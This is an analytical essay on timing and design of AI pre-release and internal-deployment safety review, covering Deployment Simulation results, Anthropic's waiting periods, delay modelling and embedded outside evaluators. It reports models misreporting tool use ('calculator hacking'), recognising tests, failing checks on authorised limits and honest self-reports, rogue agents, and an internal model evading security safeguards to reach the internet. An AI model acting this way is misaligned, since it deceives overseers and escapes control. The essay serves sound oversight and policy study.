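In 2012, Carpenter and another group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that deadlines cut short the discussions at the end of a review. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) studied 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, such as withdrawals and new warnings (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). This effect is smaller and more believable than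 the one in the 2008 study.

The difficulty of the cases, rather than the deadline, may explain the later safety problems. A drug with unclear evidence takes longer to review, so it's more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches, and it's also more likely to have safety problems later. Downing and colleagues found that treatments reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events, which is easier to explain if easy cases go through quickly than if quick reviews are dangerous in themselves. The deadline could still contribute, since it might do the most harm in the cases that need more time.

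Two differences suggest that deadline pressure could be worse at an AI company than at the FDA. FDA reviewers mostly read evidence that companies have spent years collecting, so their deadline mainly limits the time for interpretation, while an AI developer's launch date can also limit the time for testing and repair. FDA reviewers also don't work for the company that wants to sell the drug.

An AI developer, however, sets its own launch date, can move it, and can sometimes fix a model within hours of finding a fault. The drug studies make it more plausible that decisions get worse as a deadline approaches, but they can't show how much risk an AI developer adds by cutting testing from two weeks to one.

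### Publishing the dates

Researchers could study drug deadlines because the dates of approvals, withdrawals and warnings are public. AI developers don't have to publish comparable dates for their tests. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist of what a model report should disclose includes "the length of time allowed for interpreting results before deployment". Citing the articles by Verma and Criddle, they argue that teams often carry out and review these tests under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely.

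Other items on the checklist make the timing more informative. Under these items, developers should report what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. They should also predict how models will perform in the near future, so safety staff can prepare for expected capabilities before the next launch.

STREAM also encourages developers to report the effort behind their tests. One of its invented sample passages describes six full-time researchers who spent eight weeks getting the best performance out of a model, which gives an idea of what McCaslin and colleagues regard as good work.

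A single duration such as "five days for interpretation" is easy to misread, because it could mean five days with the final results or five days that began with partial results from an earlier checkpoint. Readers also can't tell from it whether any time was left for repairs. STREAM grades the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves, so a developer could get full marks for clearly disclosing that its staff had one afternoon to interpret the results.

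It would be more useful for developers to publish the dates when the released checkpoint was ready, testers finished, reviewers made their recommendation and the model launched. Anyone could then calculate how long each step took. The dates wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, so developers would have little security reason to withhold them.

Learning much from the dates would take a long time, though. Suppose a company rushes six of its 12 launches, and three of the rushed launches and one of the others lead to serious problems. If rushing made no difference and the four problem launches were spread at random, there would still be a 27% chance that at least three of them were rushed. Researchers would need to combine the records of several companies and allow for the possibility that companies rush the models they consider safest.

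### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer can also try to learn more in the testing time it has. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the company's Deployment Simulation method, which predicts how a new model will behave by giving it conversations that people had with an older one. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes information that identifies users, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones.

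Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at what happened after release, although the forecasts included a change they made to the method after the model was out. Their analysis of the earlier models was entirely retrospective.

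The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If 10 messages in 100,000 contained some kind of misbehaviour, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Among all tracked behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Among those that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

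The results were less impressive compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

| Alternative forecast for GPT-5.4 | Behaviours compared | Simulation was closer for |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from difficult prompts | 9 kinds of banned content | 6 |
| Same rate as the previous model | All 20 | 11 |
| Same rate as the previous model | The 11 that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 |
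| Same rate as the previous model | The 9 that changed less | 3 |

Contrary to Williams and colleagues' prediction, the simulation didn't beat the simple assumption overall. It did better on big changes, which they reasonably point out matter most. But nobody knows before a launch which behaviours will change, so a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often a forecast of a big increase turns out to be right. The 92% figure doesn't measure that.

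The largest error was an underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search ("calculator hacking") in 1.7 out of 100,000 messages. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setup and the real one, and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

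The method's most promising result also concerns calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught the behaviour before release. It was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so they cannot estimate from this one success how often the audit would miss something.

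Deployment Simulation has a clear advantage when models can recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of those from traditional evaluations. The simulation would therefore be more likely to expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Simulating agents is harder because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, past responses, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services. Before they added this information, a model trying to pick the real run out of a pair chose the simulated one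 only 11.6% of the time. Afterward, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Before GPT-5.5's release, the researchers tested it in this way using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI says the method has informed its deployment decisions, but doesn't describe delaying or cancelling a launch because of a forecast.

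Outsiders can make less accurate forecasts without OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. This method could be useful to an outside evaluator with only a few days of access to a model.

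For the developer, the main saving is in preparation. Once the graders and software exist, staff can rerun them on each checkpoint, including the final one, without writing new prompts. But the simulation can't shorten repairs, and it misses rare faults. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is

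1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures every day. OpenAI therefore still relies on deliberate attacks and specialised tests for rare dangers.

### Releasing, watching and repairing

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models, watching how people use them and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had recently resigned from the company, attacked this approach in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Robinson had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches during three and a half years at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That is an average of one launch every three and a half months.

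Robinson wrote that trial and error, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as AI systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He also wrote, in passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), that he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

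Robinson's account of his daily work supports the concern about time more directly. He considered staying to push for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that "my colleagues and I were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to even think about big changes. People who are always preparing the next launch report have no time to improve later ones. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come partly from outside the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he also thought that specific rules and new laws would not be enough.

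OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was strengthening security in its testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to detect problems earlier in training.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. According to OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do and whether it accurately reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More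 Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

This is good evidence that tests before release can stop a launch at OpenAI. The finding came while there was still some time to act, and it concerned the model's behaviour, which is harder to repair than a filter. But OpenAI could give up this model relatively easily, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it. The industry was also under pressure to slow down at the time, according to the headline of Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). A harder test would be whether OpenAI would stop the launch of a model it needed to catch up with a competitor.

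The best argument for iterative deployment is that some faults appear only in use. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people change their behaviour in response to an AI system and find uses for it that its developers never intended. They cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, as an example. Errors can also build up when a system's outputs influence the people who supply its next inputs. Longer laboratory testing won't reproduce millions of people adapting to a new product, and a developer that waited for a perfect model would never release one.

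This argument is correct, but it applies only to faults that tests can't find, and better tests keep reducing their number. For example, Williams and colleagues showed that replaying old conversations would have revealed calculator hacking, which had seemed detectable only in real use. A developer that shortens its tests because users will find the remaining faults anyway also leaves users with faults it could have found itself.

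The argument for iterative deployment also depends on the first failure being small enough to repair. OpenAI could reverse the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but repairs get expensive when agents have acted on other people's computers. The News International reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, and Bot Mutiny reported that the company was spending over $500,000 a day searching 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, releasing it and repairing faults afterwards would be a very bad plan. Iterative deployment therefore makes sense for ordinary faults in a limited release, but Robinson's standard is more suitable for the dangers that OpenAI classes as severe.

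Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also has a weakness, because nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave far better than AI researchers can predict how a model will. An AI company could therefore copy nuclear procedures and still be surprised. Robinson seems to accept part of this, since he called the AI industry's measures of whether models share human values "coarse". He concluded that companies should hold back on capabilities until the measures improve, which is a stronger demand than more time between the final checkpoint and the launch.

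More time before launch would not have prevented Robinson's main example either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during such a test, so a review scheduled for the weeks before public release would have come too late.

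## Review before a new model is used inside the company

The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of a model causing harm before anyone decided whether to release it. If a developer finishes training a model on 1 June and plans to release it on 1 September, a review in the last week of August may come after employees and automated systems have used the model for almost three months. The reviewers can still protect the public, but they can't undo what has already happened inside the company.

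### What can go wrong before release

The case for earlier review goes back at least to 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR objected to treating a model as completely safe before its developer deploys it. Before then, employees could misuse the model, or the model could act against its developer's intentions. An agent that works for the developer may also have access to source code and servers that a customer's agent would never have.

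A model's weights can be stolen even when nobody is using the model. The thief can then run it without the company's filters and monitoring, even if the company later decides not to release it. METR therefore called for earlier tests of dangerous abilities, better forecasts of those abilities before training, and more attention to security throughout development.

A model can also help to build its successor. For example, it might write some of the code that selects training data, and that code might let through examples that teach bad behaviour. If reviewers block the model's release months later, the successor may already have learned from those examples.

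Models already do some of this work. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories, according to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document. The share was below 10% before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in early 2025. Much of this code may have little to do with training, and lines of code are a poor measure of a model's contribution to research. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI can't yet build its own successor without people but may be able to soon.

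### The gap between internal and public models

Developers kept some of the most capable models of 2026 from the public for months. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, noted that Anthropic had so far kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months. On 30 September Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

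These cases show that the public had to wait, but not what employees did with the models in the meantime. An incident at OpenAI is more direct evidence of internal risk. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

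An extra month of release review can widen the gap between internal and public models, because the public uses an older model for another month while the developer's researchers continue with the new one. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore argues against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. This seems right for risks that arise inside the company, but a longer review can still prevent customers from misusing the model.

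### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Three of them delay work inside the company:

| Measure | What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited internal deployment | Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls | Restricted use of the model |
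| Pretraining delay | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Research with existing models |
| Waiting period | Use of each frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training | Safety and security work with the new model |

Press reports have confused these with Anthropic's pause in general release. Johnson wrote that the release pause was six weeks long, but that is the length of the pretraining delay. The release pause depends on the misuse classifiers and has no fixed length. The headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) could describe either measure.

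A release pause keeps a finished model from the public, but employees may still be able to use it. A pretraining delay postpones the risks from a future model but doesn't reduce the risks from existing ones.

The limited internal deployment comes closest to a gate, because Anthropic made wider use conditional on further testing and better controls. An outsider would need to know which employees kept their access and what result would have kept the model restricted to judge how strict it was.

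Anthropic wants to use its six-week delay in pretraining to protect its weights better and improve alignment, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. According to Lotz, no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. These moves may matter more than the delay itself, since a delay reduces risk only if people use the time to fix problems.

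The 14-day wait is an experiment, and Anthropic has not committed to it permanently. It is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for a legal requirement. BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately working on the next generation.

### Choices in designing a wait

Earlier in November, Wang (2026) proposed a stricter wait than Anthropic's in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days afterwards could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, so it no longer matches if anyone changes them. The auditor can use it to tell whether the model in use is the one that went through the waiting period,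 but not whether anyone tested it.

Wang would start with a wait of 10 calendar days before a new model is used inside the company, and possibly increase it to 90. More capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as faults that appear only when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time or when a model remembers earlier sessions. The wait could instead last until the model meets some condition, but then someone has to define the condition and judge whether the model has met it.

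Wang's rule blocks all internal use of a new model except safety testing, while Anthropic's blocks only research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic's rule is less disruptive but harder to check. For example, an engineer might use the new model to speed up a data-processing system that serves both safety and capabilities research, and it isn't obvious whether the rule blocks that.

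Neither rule stops the developer from training the model further. Wang considered blocking the next checkpoint as well, but decided that this would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the delay, and the model could improve suddenly once training resumed.

**When the review period starts.** A developer could start the review period at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the one it deploys. Starting at the first causes the least delay, but the early test results may not apply to the final model. Wang's rule sets a separate review period for each checkpoint. Anthropic counts from the end of training, which is somewhat open to interpretation because developers can keep adjusting a model for months.

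**Which models to cover.** Wang proposes applying the rule to a model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A minimum capability level would keep harmless models exempt, and there would be a penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption.

Comparing a checkpoint with the last model that went through the waiting period, instead of the last model in use, stops a developer from avoiding the wait through a series of small upgrades. If "substantially" meant 20% better on some measure, no single 5% upgrade would reach the limit, but the fourth would bring the total to about 22% (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22), and the developer would have to wait.

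In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage when the developer finishes a repaired version that could counter it. The body that sets the rules would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed time.

### One checkpoint under the rule

Suppose a model is capable enough for Wang's rule to apply, and the wait is 10 days.

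| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer saves checkpoint A, files its hash and starts safety tests |
| 4 March | Training has continued, and the developer saves checkpoint B and files its hash |
| 6 March | Testers find that A sometimes claims to have checked its code when it hasn't |
| 9 March | Extra training removes the fault, and the developer files the hash of the repaired checkpoint, C |
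| 11 March | Employees may use A |
| 14 March | Employees may use B, which has the same fault |
| 19 March | Employees may use C |

The tests found the fault on the sixth day, and the developer repaired it three days later. But the repair changed the weights, so the repaired checkpoint, C, had to begin its own waiting period. For eight days, the rule allowed employees to use the faulty checkpoint but not the repaired one.

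A responsible developer would keep using its old model until 19 March. A developer in a hurry might use A with a filter or a warning, since these don't change the weights or restart the waiting period. A fixed wait can therefore lead developers to choose fixes outside the model, as can a late test before public release.

The auditor could reduce this problem by counting most of A's wait toward C's if the two were similar enough. But somebody would have to decide what counts as similar, and even a little extra training can introduce a new fault. A simpler addition would be to forbid the use of any checkpoint with an unresolved serious finding.

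The example also shows why the rule wouldn't stop research. If the developer saved and tested a new checkpoint every day, researchers would always have one that was 10 days old. They would work slightly behind the newest version, and the developer would have to do a lot of testing.

### How much delay a wait produces

Amodei compares a waiting period to the control rods that limit the speed of a nuclear reactor. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much a waiting period would slow AI down. They used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how progress accelerates as AI takes over more AI research. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

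The effect is limited mainly because researchers can carry on with the best model that has already completed its wait. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, and a wait lasts *W* days. Researchers get through some of the work at the old speed during the wait, so the wait delays them by

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait sets research back 20 days. If it makes research five times as fast, the same wait sets it back 48 days. Waiting therefore delays research most when the new model is a big improvement, which is also when a developer has the most reason to test it carefully.

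These delays add up over generations of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but they would delay research by that much only if it stopped completely during each wait. With a speed-up of 1.5 times per generation, the formula gives a total delay of 28 days.

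*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Length of wait | Delay to automated AI research, Lifland | Delay to automated white-collar work, Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|---|
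| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the same model, so they are not independent. Lifland's figures are medians with high uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might use many small upgrades without waiting.

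The same modelling suggests that delaying pretraining by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the next model can start training with better methods. Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be true, because a company can lose sales and its lead over competitors through a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

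In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait falls well short of this. A crude linear extrapolation from their two estimates suggests that a developer would have to wait about six months after each model to gain a full year, so 14 days seems far too short if the aim is to gain years.

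### Releasing the model first

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that the public be able to use a model for at least 90 days before the developer can use it to help build its successor. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects this to alert governments and the public to what AI can do, make it harder for one company to gain too much power, and help researchers improve alignment.

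Patel thinks the gap between internal and public models will grow without such a rule. When progress speeds up, a three-month lag means a larger difference in ability. Public release also takes work that contributes little to AI research, such as building classifiers and user interfaces, arranging secure access through cloud companies and dealing with lawyers. A company racing towards superintelligence may decide that sales of its current model aren't worth the distraction, especially if each release provokes anger about lost jobs.

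Some people object that certain models are too dangerous for the public. Patel replies that those models are then also too dangerous to build their successors. He compares keeping such a model for internal research to leaving a dog that is too dangerous for the park at home with a baby. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a user making a biological weapon, nobody should trust them to catch agents sabotaging the next model.

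This is a good argument about models that might act against their developers, but it works less well for misuse. A public model has to withstand strangers who try thousands of ways to get forbidden help, whereas a company can choose which employees have access and watch them closely. A biology classifier could be too weak for public release even if the company's monitoring of its own research agents was adequate. The problems of public release therefore only partly overlap with the problems of self-improvement, though Patel calls them a subset.

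His rule would also give developers a new reason to release models early, because their researchers couldn't use a model for this work until 90 days after its release. He says companies should still take the time to build safeguards, but if that delayed a release, their researchers would also have to wait longer to use the model for this work.

Patel would let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to catch up. Ninety days of public use would then reveal a lot about the model's honesty and resistance to misuse, but much less about how it behaves when it does AI research. Developers would still need internal tests for that.

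### Limiting computing power instead

A government could also cap the computing power a company uses for AI research and development. Researchers usually have to train and test models to find out whether an idea works. A cap would limit those experiments whichever model suggested them, so researchers couldn't avoid it by going back to an older model.

Amodei is open to caps on computing power but prefers rules that block training or deployment until safeguards match a model's abilities. According to Johnson, he thinks such rules encourage companies to build safer technology. A cap doesn't reward safety, because a company with excellent safeguards gets no more computing power than a careless one.

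Lifland thinks caps are more promising. He says contested judgements about which models to block are hard to avoid because no one can currently assess the risks well. A regulator enforcing a cap mainly has to measure computing power, which is easier than deciding whether a safety argument is good enough. But the regulator still has to separate computing used for research from computing used to serve customers. Better methods would also let researchers achieve more under the same cap.

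The AI Futures Project doesn't think Anthropic's measures are nearly enough. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would have American companies continue as slowly as they could without losing.

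Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. A longer version of the waiting period could provide a useful part of that time if a year or two is enough, but a wait of 60 or 90 days would provide very little of it if the work takes ten years.

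### Does a fixed wait improve testing?

Even if a waiting period barely slowed AI progress, it could be worthwhile if it helped a developer find and fix faults before employees relied on a model. But 14 days is short by the usual standards for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice as calling at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. According to AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, assessing a substantially new system often takes at least that long.

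METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, worked on its evaluation for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. A 14-day wait starting on the day METR got access would have ended on 24 July, eight days before those results. A developer's own testers can start sooner and may work faster, so two weeks could be enough for automated tests and some repairs. It probably isn't enough for a careful outside assessment.

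A fixed wait may also reduce the pressure to rush testing. When researchers are impatient to use a new model, every day of testing looks like a delay. If nobody can use the model for research until day 14 anyway, managers gain nothing by asking testers to finish on day 5. This is plausible, but no one seems to have compared testing with and without a fixed wait.

The wait could also create deadline pressure. Under Anthropic's rule, day 14 is the earliest date for capabilities research, but teams might start treating it as the date the model becomes available. A tester with an unexplained result on day 13 would then face the same pressure as one who finds a problem just before a public launch. If the developer begins testing only on day 10, the first nine days delay use without producing any evidence.

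A waiting period before internal use is more useful if the developer must also meet a condition, such as finishing a set of tests and resolving every serious finding. The fixed number of days would then be a minimum, and the developer would wait longer if it hadn't met the condition. Anthropic's limited internal deployment had a similar condition, and OpenAI treats internal use as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

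Anthropic's experiment could provide the missing evidence if the company published the dates of each wait and any changes it made because of what it found. If, after several models, the company had never repaired, restricted or held back a model because of something it learned during the 14 days, the wait would have mainly delayed use.

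## Outside evaluators and legal deadlines

To check whether a developer used a waiting period to fix anything, an outside evaluator would need access while the work was going on. Evaluators have often arrived later, with a few weeks to test a nearly finished model. In 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, began letting some outside evaluators work inside the company. Governments have also set deadlines, but most are for publishing reports.

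### A few weeks before launch

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025 followed the older arrangement. OpenAI launched the model six days after METR shared its preliminary results. That was enough time to adjust a filter but probably not to retrain a model. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before METR published it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from several companies before release. In 2024 it examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart. The two institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had changed its classifiers and other protections in response to more than a dozen reports from the UK institute about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. But the institute relied on the company's cooperation and could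 not order it to delay a release.

Some outside reviews cover a company's argument instead of its model. METR's evaluators read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, saw a draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions for the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The review improved the document, but Opus 4.6 had been in public use since February.

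METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that falls between short reviews and permanent access. From 16 February to 16 March, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The review wasn't tied to a launch, so it could cover models that the public had never used.

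### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.

Six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices in October, using the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the firm's part of the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards.

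Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to staff. They could therefore learn what published reports usually leave out, such as whether and when a tester's warning reached the person who approved the launch.

| | Short access before launch | Embedded evaluation |
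|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | The model, sometimes its reasoning and safeguards, and documents the company provides | Training, internal tools, deployment decisions and staff, within agreed limits |
| When findings reach the developer | Usually in the last weeks before launch, or afterwards | At any stage, including during training |
| What the evaluator can do about them | Advise, and publish on terms agreed with the company | Advise, and publish with redactions, but not stop a release |

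The terms of publication matter because publishing is the strongest action these evaluators can take. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

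METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than leaving the gaps unexplained. But METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on the points where another expert might disagree.

METR also used this access to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Anthropic may have heard the criticism sooner, but almost four months is too long for a warning about a threshold meant to give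 early notice.

METR's team arrived only in October, so the delay isn't a fair test of embedding. A better test would be how quickly the team reports on the next model and whether Anthropic changes anything before deploying that model.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months inside the company studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.

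OpenAI gives each group the access it considers necessary for that group's assessment. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

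Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. This seems right, because an employee normally doesn't need a separate agreement for each question, and an evaluator who can see only one training run can't tell whether the worst problems are in another.

Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. That may make it useful, because researchers who hear about a fault during a training run can still correct it. But it gives the public less assurance than an independent report.

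### What happens if a company ignores them

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

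Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent for embedding. The comparison leaves out that supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers, which is their most important feature. A bank can't remove them when it dislikes their findings, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation.

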